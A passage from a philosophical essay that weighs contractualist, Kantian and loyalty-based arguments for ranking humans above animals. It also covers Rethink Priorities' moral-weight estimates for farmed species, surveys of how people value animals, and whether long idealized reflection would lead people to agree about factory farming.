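T. M. Scanlon's version, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is more favorable to animals. He holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (Elmore, 2021) explains that Scanlon thinks we owe this sort of justification only to beings who can hold attitudes for reasons and revise them. But he does not think this covers all of morality. In his view, pain is bad whoever feels it, and hurting an animal without good reason is wrong in a broader sense, even though it does not wrong the animal. Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, quotes Scanlon as saying that failing to respond to animal pain is "a moral fault."

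Scanlon's theory gives babies full protection because they are at an early stage of the same life that adults lead. Some people have disabilities that mean they will never reason, but he thinks the fact that they were born to humans gives us strong reason to treat them as we treat everyone else. We would do this by imagining trustees who could reject principles on their behalf. He grants that the theory could give animals trustees too, but he prefers a version that doesn't, partly because he thinks the badness of pain already explains most of what we should do for them.

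Elmore agrees with Matthew Talbert that this is speciesism, whatever Scanlon calls it. If having human parents is enough to earn someone a trustee, regardless of what he can do, then species decides who gets one. Talbert also points out that Scanlon's test depends on what people could reject if they were thoughtful enough, not on what they actually reject. In effect, everyone already has a trustee, and it looks arbitrary to refuse one to a pig. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Scanlon's behalf that we can't meaningfully justify ourselves to animals, so our duties concerning them must differ in kind from our duties to one another. This is a fair point about pigs, but it is equally true of some humans, and for them Scanlon has to rely on kinship.

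Scanlon's theory also makes it hard to say how strong the objection to farming is. It does not let people reject a principle because of something bad unless that thing is bad for them. As Elmore explains, someone who wants to help suffering animals can reject a rule that would force her to ignore them, but not one that lets other people ignore them. Parfit thought, for reasons concerning future generations, that Scanlon should drop this restriction. Without the restriction, anyone could reject a principle that permitted factory farming by pointing to the suffering involved.

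### Choosing rules without knowing one's species

John Rawls asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance," without knowing their own sex, talents, wealth or place in society. Donald VanDeVeer proposed in 1979 that they should not know their species either, and Tom Regan and Mark Rowlands later developed similar ideas. Rowlands argues that Rawls hides talent and wealth because nobody deserves the family or abilities they start life with, and that nobody deserves to be human or able to reason either. If the people choosing the rules might turn out to be chickens, they would presumably ban factory farming out of self-interest.

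Carruthers resists this on several grounds. He says Rawls designed the veil to hide features that people already agree are morally irrelevant, such as race, and he guesses that a clear majority think species is relevant. This may be an adequate defence of Rawls, but it doesn't help predict the outcome of reflection, because reflection might change the majority's opinion.

Carruthers has a stronger case with Scanlon's version of contractualism, in which the parties know who they are. Men can see that women would veto a rule favouring men, so they don't propose it. None of the parties would veto a rule favouring humans, and some would veto a rule protecting animals because of the burden it would put on them. Babies have no veto either, which is why Carruthers needs his argument about what parents would do.

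His deepest reply, in *Contractualism and Animals*, is that humans construct morality so that they can live together. This explains where moral rules come from and why anyone would care about them. The explanation no longer works if the parties have to consider life as a chicken, because we would need to believe that chickens matter before we had a reason to set up the choice that way.

Norcross makes the opposite accusation, that all the well-known social contract theories beg the question against animals. Both accusations seem right, because the choice of which lives the parties might lead largely determines what they will choose. The veil is a poor way to find out who counts, though it is a good way to work out what fairness requires among those we already take to count.

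Bauer and Svolba try to settle who is protected without choosing the members in advance. They suggest that the parties would protect anyone in whom they can recognise themselves. A pharaoh can imagine a slave's life, or think that he might have been born to other parents, and anyone can see that she might have been born with a severe disability. Bauer and Svolba deny that we can recognise ourselves in a cat, so they give animals less than full moral status. But people vary in how well they can imagine other lives, and many recognise something of themselves in a frightened dog. Firth's ideal observer, who can picture every fact at once, might recognise more than we do.

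### Kant and Korsgaard

Immanuel Kant held that rational beings are ends in themselves and that we must never treat them merely as means. In *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect*, Garthoff cites a passage in which Kant imagines the first time a human told a sheep that nature gave it its skin for his benefit. From then on, Kant says, humans saw animals as tools rather than fellow creatures. Allen Wood calls this the "ghastly inference." Kant did oppose cruelty to animals, but because he thought it corrupts the person who is cruel, a reason much like Carruthers's.

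Taken literally, Kant's principle protects only those with fully developed reason, which leaves out babies as well as sheep. Wood suggests amending it so that we must also respect the parts that make up reason, such as desire and preference. This would protect babies, severely disabled people and many animals. Garthoff doubts that the amendment works. Someone who values the interstate highways because they make travel efficient must also value their bridges, but has no reason to value a bridge that isn't connected to the highways. Likewise, respect for reason might require us to value desire in beings who reason without requiring us to value it in sheep.

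Christine Korsgaard, the best-known Kantian to write about animals, starts from what people commit themselves to whenever they act. On Garthoff's account, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When I decide on reflection to pursue something I want, I treat getting it as good, so that other people would need a reason to interfere.
2. The fact that I want it can't be what makes it good, because some of the things people want are bad.
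3. So I must be treating my own rational choice as what gives it value, which commits me to valuing rational choice in everyone.
4. Some of the things I choose, such as avoiding pain, are good for me because I am a conscious animal, and would be good for me even if I could not reason.
5. So I am committed to the value of avoiding pain for every conscious animal.

Korsgaard argues that an opponent who accepts that pain matters in beings who can reason, but denies that it matters in any others, is lying or deceiving himself. She compares him to a white man who says that when he values his freedom, he values only the freedom of white men. If a genetic test revealed that he was really a black woman, he would have to agree that his freedom did not matter, and nobody believes that he would. She also borrows a test from Gibbard, in which you are about to lose your ability to reason and can decide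 now whether someone will torture you afterwards. You would care what happens, so you don't really think that pain stops mattering when reason is gone.

The test is effective against anyone who thinks that only rational beings' pain matters, but it is weaker against someone who cares about her future self because it will be her, or because it will still be human. Street also denies step 3. She thinks that a person can value her own choices without being committed to valuing anyone else's, and her coherent Caligula would be impossible if Korsgaard were right. Garthoff also rejects Korsgaard's version of the argument. He proposes that consciousness is enough for moral standing and that rational beings have a higher standing, which would keep humans first while protecting animals for their own sake.

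Korsgaard herself does not put humans first. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that nothing is important except to someone, so it makes no sense to say that humans are simply more important than other animals.

### Loyalty to human beings

Bernard Williams did not think that human priority needed a theory of this kind. In "The Human Prejudice," published posthumously in 2006, he agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, but only because nothing does. Things matter to us, and one of them is whether someone is a human being. He asks what we would do if wise and fair-minded aliens concluded, on good impartial grounds, that the best policy for the world would be disastrous for humanity. If someone defended the aliens' policy, Williams thinks the question to ask would be which side that person was on.

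Williams also objects to appeals to an ideal observer. He thinks that if we really took in all the suffering in the world and let it guide us, we would want to destroy the planet. He takes this as a sign that nobody should try to look at life from the observer's position. If he is right, a procedure that made people perfectly impartial would replace their values with somebody else's rather than help them discover their own.

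Kieran Setiya defends a related position in "Humanism" (2018). He argues that being human is itself a reason for concern, not just a sign that someone can think or feel. This theory includes infants and disabled people more easily than any other here, because they are human regardless of what they can do or might have done.

A white supremacist could also ask Williams's question, "Which side are you on?" Williams replies that racists rarely offer someone's race as a reason by itself. They claim that other races are stupid or dangerous, and those claims fail under scrutiny, whereas "he's a human being" needs no such support. This is true of most racists, but one could drop the false claims and appeal only to loyalty to his race. Street would have to call him coherent. The difference between him and Williams may be that he must live among people who can demand a justification from him, and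 loyalty to his race doesn't give them one. Animals never demand a justification, but that is little evidence that they have no complaint.

Loyalty also has limits. I may rescue my sister before a stranger, but I may not rob the stranger to buy her a present. Scanlon, in an example that Elmore discusses, imagines a friend who would steal someone's kidney to save you. He finds this chilling because it suggests the friend doesn't respect people and just happens to like you. So Williams's aliens are a poor model for farming, because hens don't threaten everything humans care about, as the aliens do. Williams thought concern for animals was a proper part of a human outlook, and his argument doesn't show how little concern would be enough.

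### Kinds and what might have been

*Moral Status*, a chapter that defends sentience as the basis of moral standing, raises a further objection to Carl Cohen's claim that rights belong to humans as a kind. Every human also belongs to other kinds, including the primates, the mammals and the vertebrates, and it seems arbitrary to base rights on species rather than on one of these. Cohen could answer that we judge whether something has gone wrong with a being by the standard of its species, which is why being unable to speak is an impairment in a human but not in a mouse. But this only explains why we consider the human unlucky, and Bauer and Svolba have already argued that bad luck doesn't confer rights.

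In "What's Wrong with Speciesism?" (2016), Shelly Kagan suspects that most people who put humans first are not really speciesists. They would give Superman, an alien, full moral standing because he is a person, meaning a rational and self-aware being. Kagan suggests that a being might also count for more if it could have been a person, even if it is not one and never will be. He calls this view modal personism. A baby will normally become a person, and someone with a severe cognitive disability from birth could have been one if things had gone differently, but a pig could not.

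This runs into the same difficulty as the appeal to misfortune, since what someone might have become does not make his pain any worse. It is also unclear who could have been a person. If scientists invented a drug that gave chimpanzees human intelligence, every chimpanzee could have been a person, while a human whose condition was genetic from conception perhaps could not. A defender can reply that only close possibilities count, or that closer ones count for more, though then some disabled people would count for less than others. Kagan presents the view as one a thoughtful person could hold without prejudice, and it does seem to be.

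### Ranking humans first and condemning factory farms

People who argue about human priority often confuse the question of whose interests should come first when a human and an animal both stand to lose something comparable with the question of how small a human benefit can be and still justify making an animal suffer badly. Someone who would save one child from a burning barn before any number of pigs has answered only the first question. She could still think that cheaper bacon doesn't justify keeping a sow in a crate for most of its life.

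Of the theories above, only Carruthers's includes an explicit defence of factory farming, which depends on ignoring the customer's role and on the claim that sympathy for animals is bad for people. Cohen denies that animals have rights but accepts that humans have a duty to treat them humanely, so his view could support or oppose factory farming. Kant allowed people to kill animals quickly and without pain, but condemned agonising experiments done merely from curiosity. It is hard to see how a battery cage could meet that standard. On Scanlon's view, causing severe suffering for slight gains is objectionable, though how strong the objection is remains open. Loyalty of Williams's kind is compatible with either accepting or rejecting factory farming.

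Other views rank humans first and clearly condemn the farms. In *How to Count Animals* (2019), Kagan argues that animals count for less than people, but calls the way people treat them a moral horror. According to *Moral Status*, an equal amount of pain matters equally in a bird and a human, but persons have rights against being sacrificed for the greater good, and the simplest sentient animals have no such rights. This view gives humans a substantial advantage but still rules out inflicting months of misery on animals for a slightly cheaper meal. Garthoff's view, which gives rational beings higher standing, seems to rule this out too.

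So after a long reflection, nearly everyone could believe that humans come first, and factory farming could still have ended. People could also end up holding Carruthers's view, or being coherently indifferent in Street's sense. The human-first views differ more sharply about wild animals. Scanlon, as Parfit quotes him, says that we have reason to relieve animals' pain as well as to prevent it, which would apply to a starving deer. Carruthers's theory would require only that we not be the sort of people who enjoy watching it starve.

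## Whether animals would count a little or a lot

Idealized reflection could lead everyone to agree that chickens matter for their own sake and still leave chicken farming unchanged. A being's moral weight is how much its interests count against comparable interests of others, and it can be very small. If a chicken's misery counts for almost nothing, cheap meat can outweigh it. Most people already think that animals matter and that humans matter far more, so much of their disagreement with someone like V, the vegetarian in Michael Huemer's dialogues, is about how much more humans matter.

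### Equal interests, smaller capacities and lower status

Singer's principle of equal consideration, which philosophers also call unitarianism, counts equal pains equally, but it leaves open how much pain a chicken can feel. Two people who accept the principle could differ a hundredfold on how much a chicken's suffering matters, if one believes that a badly injured chicken feels nearly as much pain as a badly injured person and the other believes it feels only a dull ache.

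Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, tried to fill this gap with its Moral Weight Project, which the philosopher Bob Fischer led from 2021 to 2023. The researchers assumed that equal amounts of welfare count equally, then estimated how much welfare members of each species can have. On this approach, a pig counts for less than a person only to the extent that its best and worst experiences are less intense. Some philosophers doubt even that difference. Faria (2024), reviewing Tatjana Višak's book *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, treats it as an open question whether species differ in their capacity for welfare at all.

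Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, gives animals a lower moral status than people, so he counts their pain for less even when it is equally intense. Suppose the same injury causes a person ten units of pain and a chicken three. Singer would count the chicken's pain as three. If Kagan gave chickens a tenth of a person's status (my figure, for illustration), he would count it as 0.3.

One objection is that this counts the same difference twice. The chicken's simpler mind has already reduced its pain from ten units to three, and Kagan then uses that simplicity again to make each unit matter less. He could answer that how much is at stake for an individual is a separate question from how much those stakes matter. But if status rises with mental capacity, it should also vary among humans, and Sebo raises this in his 2019 review, *How to Count Animals, more or less*, as one of the difficulties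 facing any theory of degrees. Van der Deijl rejects two of the central premises in Kagan's argument, and Rethink Priorities calls the hierarchical view very hard to defend. Most people nonetheless seem to hold some version of it.

### How Rethink Priorities built its estimates

The project estimated what it calls a welfare range, the gap between the best and worst states an individual can be in at a given time, with the human range set at 1. The researchers assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly, so they had to compare how intense these experiences can be in different species.

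No instrument measures how intensely an animal can feel, so researchers at Rethink Priorities began with theories about what feelings are for. Feelings may mark things as good or bad, let an animal compare unlike options such as food and safety, or help it learn. If any of this is right, the intensity of an animal's feelings might be related to how complex its thinking and decisions are, and how rich its emotions are. The researchers searched the scientific literature on eleven farmed species for more than ninety relevant traits, including parental care and the ability to stop a behaviour that no longer brings a reward. They judged whether each species probably had each trait, and marked it "unknown" if they found nothing. *The Welfare Range Table* reports that they rarely found evidence that an animal lacked a trait, and that many of the traits they knew least about were emotional ones.

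Several models then turned these judgements into numbers. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, describes three. One gives every species the same range, and another uses the number and density of neurons. The third, which Brobin says accounts for most of the estimates, adds up the traits, so a species with more of them gets a larger range. The researchers then multiplied the results by the probability that the species is sentient. The project's technical report, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, puts that probability at about 0.88 on average for chickens. The 2023 estimates also adjust for the chance that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do.

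Fischer later edited the work into a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. He wrote in a reply to Vasco Grilo's *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* that the project now endorses only what the book contains. The table compares the book's averages with the 2023 estimates for six species.

| Species | 2023, 5th percentile | 2023, median | 2023, 95th percentile | Book, mean |
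|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.27 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.073 |

The book's figure for shrimp is almost nine times higher than the 2023 estimate. The 2023 estimates left out the model that gives every species the same range, because critics could have accused the researchers of biasing the results in favour of animals. Brobin's description suggests that the book's figures include this model, which would explain part of the rise.

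A weight of 0.332 means that a chicken's best and worst moments are about a third as intense as a person's, after allowing for the chance that the chicken feels nothing. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because the value of a whole life also depends on how long it lasts and how well it goes. In the 2023 range for chickens, the top figure is more than 400 times the bottom one. Much of this spread comes from disagreement between models. For pigs, leaving out the model that relies on neuron counts raises the 5th percentile from 0.005 to 0.20.

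Rethink Priorities is more confident about rough sizes than about exact figures. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it estimates a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of each other. It thinks giving up hedonism might cut the animals' figures by about two-thirds, but not much more. In *New Open Access Book*, his announcement of the book, Fischer stands by the claim that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than the worst human ones.

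### The main criticism

*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* argues that once the project had assumed hedonism and set neuron counts aside, most of its models were different ways of weighting the same list of behavioural traits. The median for a species is therefore close to the share of traits it has, multiplied by its probability of sentience. Each trait counts as present or absent, though most come in degrees, and Brobin notes that shrimp and bonobos both count as social. He adds that a list of five thousand traits would probably widen the gap between simple and complex animals, because complex animals have many narrow abilities that a short list misses.

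Grilo objects that a method like this cannot produce a very small number. In one of the 2023 models, which weights 37 traits equally, a single trait that an animal probably lacks still gives it a range of about 0.003, however simple the animal is. He prefers to combine the project's figures with neuron counts. Chickens have about 220 million neurons and humans about 86 billion, and his method reduces the chicken's weight to about 0.03. But Brobin, who is just as sceptical of the project, thinks neuron counts are a poor guide too, since many neurons may serve tasks like arithmetic that have nothing to do with feeling.

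Fischer agreed with all of Brobin's criticisms. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own, and said that low confidence was right. He also said that treating traits as matters of degree would lower some estimates, while filling the gaps in research on neglected species such as fish and flies would raise them. He defends the project by arguing that, if feelings are what matter, we should expect species to be fairly similar and assume only the differences we can justify.

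The weights depend heavily on this rule. Someone who started from the opposite default, that a much smaller brain feels much less until shown otherwise, could read the same studies and give a chicken a hundredth of the weight. Better neuroscience might settle which default is right. If it didn't, even people who agreed that equal pains count equally could still disagree about chickens after reflecting for a very long time.

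### The hours behind one meal

A chicken raised for meat that lives for six weeks lives for about 1,000 hours. If one bird makes ten meals, each meal takes about 100 hours of a chicken's life. Six weeks is, if anything, a low figure, because farms hold roughly 10 billion such chickens at any one time and kill about 69 billion a year, which works out to an average life of about 53 days, or seven and a half weeks. Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, also estimates the animal lives and days of suffering behind each product (JLRiedi, 2026, *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026*).

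Those 100 hours are equivalent to six minutes of comparable human experience at a weight of 0.001 and 30 hours at a weight of 0.3. The table also includes the other weights for chickens from this section.

| Weight of a chicken | Where the weight comes from | Human equivalent per meal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | M's first discount, in Huemer's dialogues | 6 minutes |
| 0.002 | Rethink Priorities, 2023, 5th percentile | 12 minutes |
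| 0.029 | Grilo, adjusting for neurons | about 3 hours |
| 0.3 | slightly below the 2023 median | 30 hours |
| 0.40 | *Weighing Animal Welfare*, mean | 40 hours |
| 0.869 | Rethink Priorities, 2023, 95th percentile | 87 hours |

"Comparable" means the person is as far toward her worst possible state as the chicken is toward its own. If the average hour on the farm is halfway to the worst a chicken can feel, then at a weight of 0.3 the meal causes as much suffering as 30 hours in which a person is halfway to the worst she can feel. If the bird is comfortable for four weeks and in pain for the last two, only a third of its hours are bad, and the 30 hours become ten. If its life is neutral on average, the meal causes no net suffering at any weight. If its life is good, people who think it is a benefit to create happy animals could count that life in favour of the meal.

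A higher weight therefore makes both good and bad lives count for more, but it doesn't show which kind of life the chicken has. *Broiler welfare trade-off* (2019) describes a survey in which 27 experts, mostly scientists who study the welfare of meat chickens, scored 14 housing systems from 0 to 10. Scores like these help a farmer choose between systems, but they don't show how an hour in a barn that scored 4 compares with an hour of human discomfort. Fischer objects more generally, in *Beyond ordinal scales*, that standard welfare assessments rank conditions without measuring how much worse one is than another.

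The calculation also leaves out any harm in the killing itself, and it assumes that skipping the meal reduces the number of chickens raised by a tenth of a bird. If farmers raise only six fewer birds for every ten that people stop buying, the 30 hours falls to 18. None of these adjustments affects the result as much as changing the weight from 0.001 to 0.3.

Even a low weight could change what people eat. Someone who would swap chicken for lentils to spare a stranger an hour of misery should also do it for the chicken's sake at any weight above 0.01, if the chicken's whole life is as bad as that hour. This threshold is about a third of Grilo's figure and a fortieth of the book's.

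Small animals can count for a lot in total even if each one counts for little, because there are so many of them. Grilo uses an estimate of 230 billion farmed shrimp. At the 2023 median of 0.031, their combined capacity for welfare equals that of about 7 billion people, and at the book's 0.27, that of 62 billion. *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* concludes that if the project's numbers are roughly right, helping farmed animals is more cost-effective than helping humans on most moral positions. Grilo also extends the method to nematodes and bacteria, whose interests then far outweigh everyone else's. Fischer replied that the models were never meant for organisms whose chance of sentience is extremely low, but admitted he had no precise cut-off.

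### What people say in surveys

*Humans First* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies, with 2,217 participants, on why people put humans first. In one, 250 Americans read about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans, some described as unable to plan or to tell right from wrong and others as more capable. Participants then chose which of two individuals in urgent need to help. Most chose the human even when the chimpanzee had equal or greater abilities.

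Ability still made some difference, and participants thought it mattered more in animals than in humans. In later studies with imaginary species, many participants said every species should put its own members first, which is close to Williams's idea of loyalty. Others treated humans as more valuable from any point of view.

These results show how people rank humans and animals, but very little about how much weight they give each. Someone who always saves the human could value a chimpanzee at 99% of a human or at nothing. Studies of harm provide a bit more information about weight. According to Faunalytics' *How People Value The Lives Of Animals Relative To Humans*, participants thought it more acceptable to sacrifice animals than humans, but still had reservations about harming the animals.

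Faunalytics' *When Do 100 Dogs Equal One Human?* describes an experiment in which children and adults chose which of two sinking boats to save, with one, two, ten or a hundred humans, dogs or pigs aboard. Children were less likely than adults to put humans first. They often saved several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life and a human's equally, though they valued pigs less. So people seem to acquire part of the adult preference for humans as they grow up. They might acquire it by learning what a human life contains, which looks much like reflection, or by getting used to a society that eats pigs, which doesn't.

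Some surveys ask people directly how much animals count. The blogger Scott Alexander asked fifty Tumblr users how many animals of various species equal one adult human in moral value. *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count* reports a larger survey of 526 people. Many respondents valued each animal equally with a human, many gave it no comparable value, and many were in between. The researchers could reproduce the results of either of two earlier surveys by changing how they analysed the data.

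Even a single clear answer is hard to interpret. In one survey of this kind, the median answer for chickens was 1,000. If respondents meant that an hour of a chicken's suffering matters a thousandth as much as a human hour, the weight is 0.001. But if they were comparing a six-week life with an eighty-year life, the human life is about 700 times longer, so the same answer implies a weight of about 0.7 per hour. If a meal involves 100 hours of chicken suffering, that is equivalent to six minutes of human suffering on the first reading and 70 hours on the second. The average American eats more than a thousand chickens in a lifetime, so a typical respondent who meant the answer literally would be eating at least one person's worth of moral value. I doubt that many respondents meant that.

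The Moral Expansiveness Scale, developed by Charlie Crimston and colleagues, doesn't ask for exchange rates. Respondents place thirty targets, such as a close friend, a dolphin and a coral reef, in an inner circle of concern, an outer circle, the fringes, or outside the moral boundary. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* explains that these positions score 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that a higher total means broader concern. The scale uses degrees because a simple division into "in" and "out" may not capture how people care, according to *Moral expansiveness short form*. *The developmental origins of moral concern* reports that adults typically put animals near the boundary and villains outside it. A person who puts a friend in the inner circle and a dolphin in the outer one gives two friends the same total score as three dolphins, but she wouldn't let two friends drown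 to save three dolphins. The scale is useful for comparing respondents, but its scores can't be used as moral weights for animals.

### Whether survey numbers would survive reflection

A low weight in a survey could come from a belief about what chickens feel or from a judgement about how much their feelings matter. Someone might give chickens a weight of 0.001 because she thinks they barely feel anything. Better information could correct her if she is wrong, and the evidence behind the Rethink Priorities estimates suggests that she may well be. Someone else might accept that chickens suffer about a third as intensely as humans do and still choose 0.001. He would then be counting a chicken's suffering as about one three-hundredth as important as equally intense human suffering. That view is consistent, but he would have to justify the ratio, and most survey respondents have probably never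 noticed that they would need to.

The surveys are better evidence about how people rank humans and animals. Most people's preference for humans doesn't depend on a factual belief about intelligence, so correcting that belief probably wouldn't remove the preference. The experiment with children is some evidence the other way.

The spread of answers is harder to dismiss as carelessness. If half of a group gave chickens a weight of 1 and half gave them 0.001, the average would be about 0.5, a weight that nobody in the group chose. A procedure that averaged people's weights would treat chickens very differently from one that let people vote, even without accounting for how strongly people felt. For the group to agree, reflection would have to change the weight given by at least one of the two halves by a factor of thirty or more.

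## Whether different people's reflection would end in the same place

Someone who gives a chicken's pain the same weight as a person's and someone who gives it a thousandth of that weight could reflect for a million years and still disagree, or reflection could lead them to the same values. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) relies on some convergence, because the AI it describes would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If people still disagreed after a long reflection, they would have to settle the treatment of animals in some other way, such as a vote or a trade between groups with different values.

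### Reasons to expect agreement

Much moral disagreement may be about facts. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill present this hopeful case for convergence in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* before arguing against it. In their example, two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. More knowledge and clearer thought should remove both kinds. Two neighbours who argue about eggs may disagree only about how hens live. Huemer's M made a mistake in reasoning when he said that only human suffering counts, and he gave up the claim when V asked him about burning a cat.

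Philosophers have failed to agree after thousands of years, perhaps because ethics is too hard for human brains. Nick Bostrom, whom Moorhouse and MacAskill quote, compares the greatest philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and thinks better minds might settle questions that those philosophers could not.

People with very different worldviews also agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that these goods are useful for almost any purpose. A person who wants pleasure and a person who wants to satisfy her preferences both need a healthy body, but with much better technology they might choose lives that had little in common. Even today, people mostly lack this kind of agreement about animals. Unless comfortable hens lay more eggs, a hen's comfort is no use to someone who only wants cheap eggs.

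Some present agreement also comes from conformity, since people with unusual moral views risk losing friends and business partners. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. The general acceptance of eating meat could be partly due to conformity too. If so, reflection might weaken it, but might equally weaken the vegetarianism of someone who grew up among vegetarians.

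### Moral progress without the victims' help

If prevailing views on slavery and the position of women improved because people became wiser and better educated, animals might be next.

The changes look like improvement partly because people judge the past by values that the past produced. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the collection that includes the essay, quotes Douglas Hofstadter's image of friends standing along a beach at sunset, each of whom sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at him. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit industrial economies, or because the countries that held them won wars. A study by Jackson and Medvedev found that over forty years Western countries moved away from the rest of the world on questions such as divorce and homosexuality, though MacAskill says that he has not vetted it. All this makes the changes weaker evidence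 that reflection will produce more of them, though it doesn't show that they were bad.

The most important doubt for animals is that victims of discrimination won much of this progress by campaigning for themselves, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out. They told the majority things it did not know or preferred not to know, and they put pressure on it to stop ignoring them. Chickens cannot do either, and a hen who stops laying eggs puts no pressure on the farmer, who sends her to slaughter.

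Idealized reflection could replace the hen's testimony, since an observer who knew every fact about her life and could picture it vividly would not need her to describe it. But it would not replace the kind of pressure that helped end slavery. If people gave up slavery mainly because they came to see that it was wrong, the history is encouraging for animals. We can learn little from it about what reflection can do by itself, however, if they acted mainly because resistance and foreign pressure made slavery too expensive. Both surely played a part, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

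Most societies protect infants, who, like animals, have never campaigned for themselves. Infants have parents, though, and Carruthers based his whole case for protecting them on what parents would do. Farm animals have far fewer people to defend them, most of whom have never met the animals they are defending.

### Reflection as a random walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill think humans are only at the start of moral reflection, and that it may be at least partly like two people walking away from the same spot. After ten metres they will still be close together, whichever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

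MacAskill models each person's view as a point on a plane. Everyone starts at the same point, and each view then follows its own independent random walk. The expected distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection takes people ten times as far on average. The expected distance between any two people's views is √2 times as great, because both views are moving.

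In a simplified version, views about animals lie on a line from indifference to strong concern, and everyone starts at weak concern. If about 2% of people have reached strong concern after a century of random movement, the share would be 16% after four centuries and 42% after ten thousand years, the length MacAskill once imagined for the long reflection. It would never pass half, and just as many people would have moved equally far toward indifference. Purely random reflection would therefore leave humanity divided about animals.

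This result assumes that the steps have no preferred direction. Suppose the arguments slightly favour animals, so that each century also moves everyone toward concern by a tenth of the typical random movement. A steady push adds up in proportion to time, while random scatter grows only with the square root of time. After ten thousand years, 79% of people would have reached strong concern. With an equal push the other way, only 12% would have. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether anything pushes reflection in a particular direction, which the random walk cannot establish.

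People would talk to one another as they reflected, and under CEV they would also grow up further together, which should keep their views closer. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect technology to push views apart, because people might alter their own minds in very different ways or rely on AI advisers with different training.

### With moral facts and without them

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would reach an accurate view of what is good and be moved to promote it, whatever it turned out to be. That requires more than agreement. Many kind people would not be moved to promote whatever is good. A man who gives to a donkey sanctuary might keep giving to it even if he learned that his money could relieve far more suffering on fish farms. He cares about donkeys but isn't trying to do whatever is best, so learning what is best would not change where he gives.

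MacAskill defines moral realism as the view that there are facts about value that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If it is true, careful people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, because they are all looking for the same facts. But those facts need not fit what humans want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think the correct view would probably strike most people as weird and even alien.

How people would respond to the conclusion that factory farming is wrong depends on how moral belief is connected to motivation. Philosophers called internalists think anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong has some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people might protect themselves from that motivation by refusing to learn about the issue, as they do when they avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can believe an act is wrong and not mind doing it. In that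 case, everyone could agree that factory farming is wrong and still buy its products.

This argument is weaker for farming than for ethics as a whole. The claim that hens should not spend their lives in cages is not alien, and many people who eat eggs would accept it. A truth about animals is more likely to seem alien if it concerns nematodes or requires people to reorganise the lives of wild animals.

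If there are no objective facts about value, morality might depend on each person's own preferences. On the simplest version of this view, one outcome is better than another, relative to you, if you prefer it, and people's preferences differ. A more sophisticated version appeals to what you would prefer after idealized reflection. People would then agree only if their different ways of reflecting led to the same place. Anyone who doubts that there are objective facts about value has little reason to believe in one objectively correct way to find out what to value, though an antirealist could still claim that there is one.

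Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that ethics contains many "free parameters," settings that neither logic nor evidence fixes. Two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and how much each is worth.

One such setting is how much suffering counts against happiness. MacAskill says that in draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral views, he ends up giving suffering about four to ten times as much weight. Suppose a chicken on a better farm has 800 pleasant hours and 200 unpleasant hours of equal intensity. Its life is good if suffering and happiness count equally, neutral if suffering counts four times as much, and clearly bad if it counts ten times as much. Two people could agree on every fact about this chicken and still disagree about whether the farm harmed it.

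People can also differ in how they reflect, including how much they trust an intuition when it conflicts with a simple principle. Caplan and Huemer disagree about factory farming partly because Huemer trusts the premises of the argument against it and Caplan trusts his sense that the conclusion is absurd. More thought would not lead them to agree if each kept the same trust in his starting point.

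### Too many ways to idealize

A person who wants to act on what an idealized version of herself would value still has to decide which version. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that nothing outside her can make this choice.

One proposal is to give the person reflecting full information. Carlsmith points out that no human brain could hold it, so he imagines "galaxy Joe," a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that compute something Carlsmith cannot understand. Carlsmith is more attracted to a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has gone wrong. He also can't check galaxy Joe's values against the true ones, because on the theory he is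 considering, the idealized self's values determine what is valuable for him.

The order in which people learn things could also matter. One woman might read Singer at sixteen and work on a pig farm at thirty, and another might do the reverse. Both would end up with the same information, but one might become a campaigner and the other a farmer. Requiring that people be fully informed does not determine which order is right.

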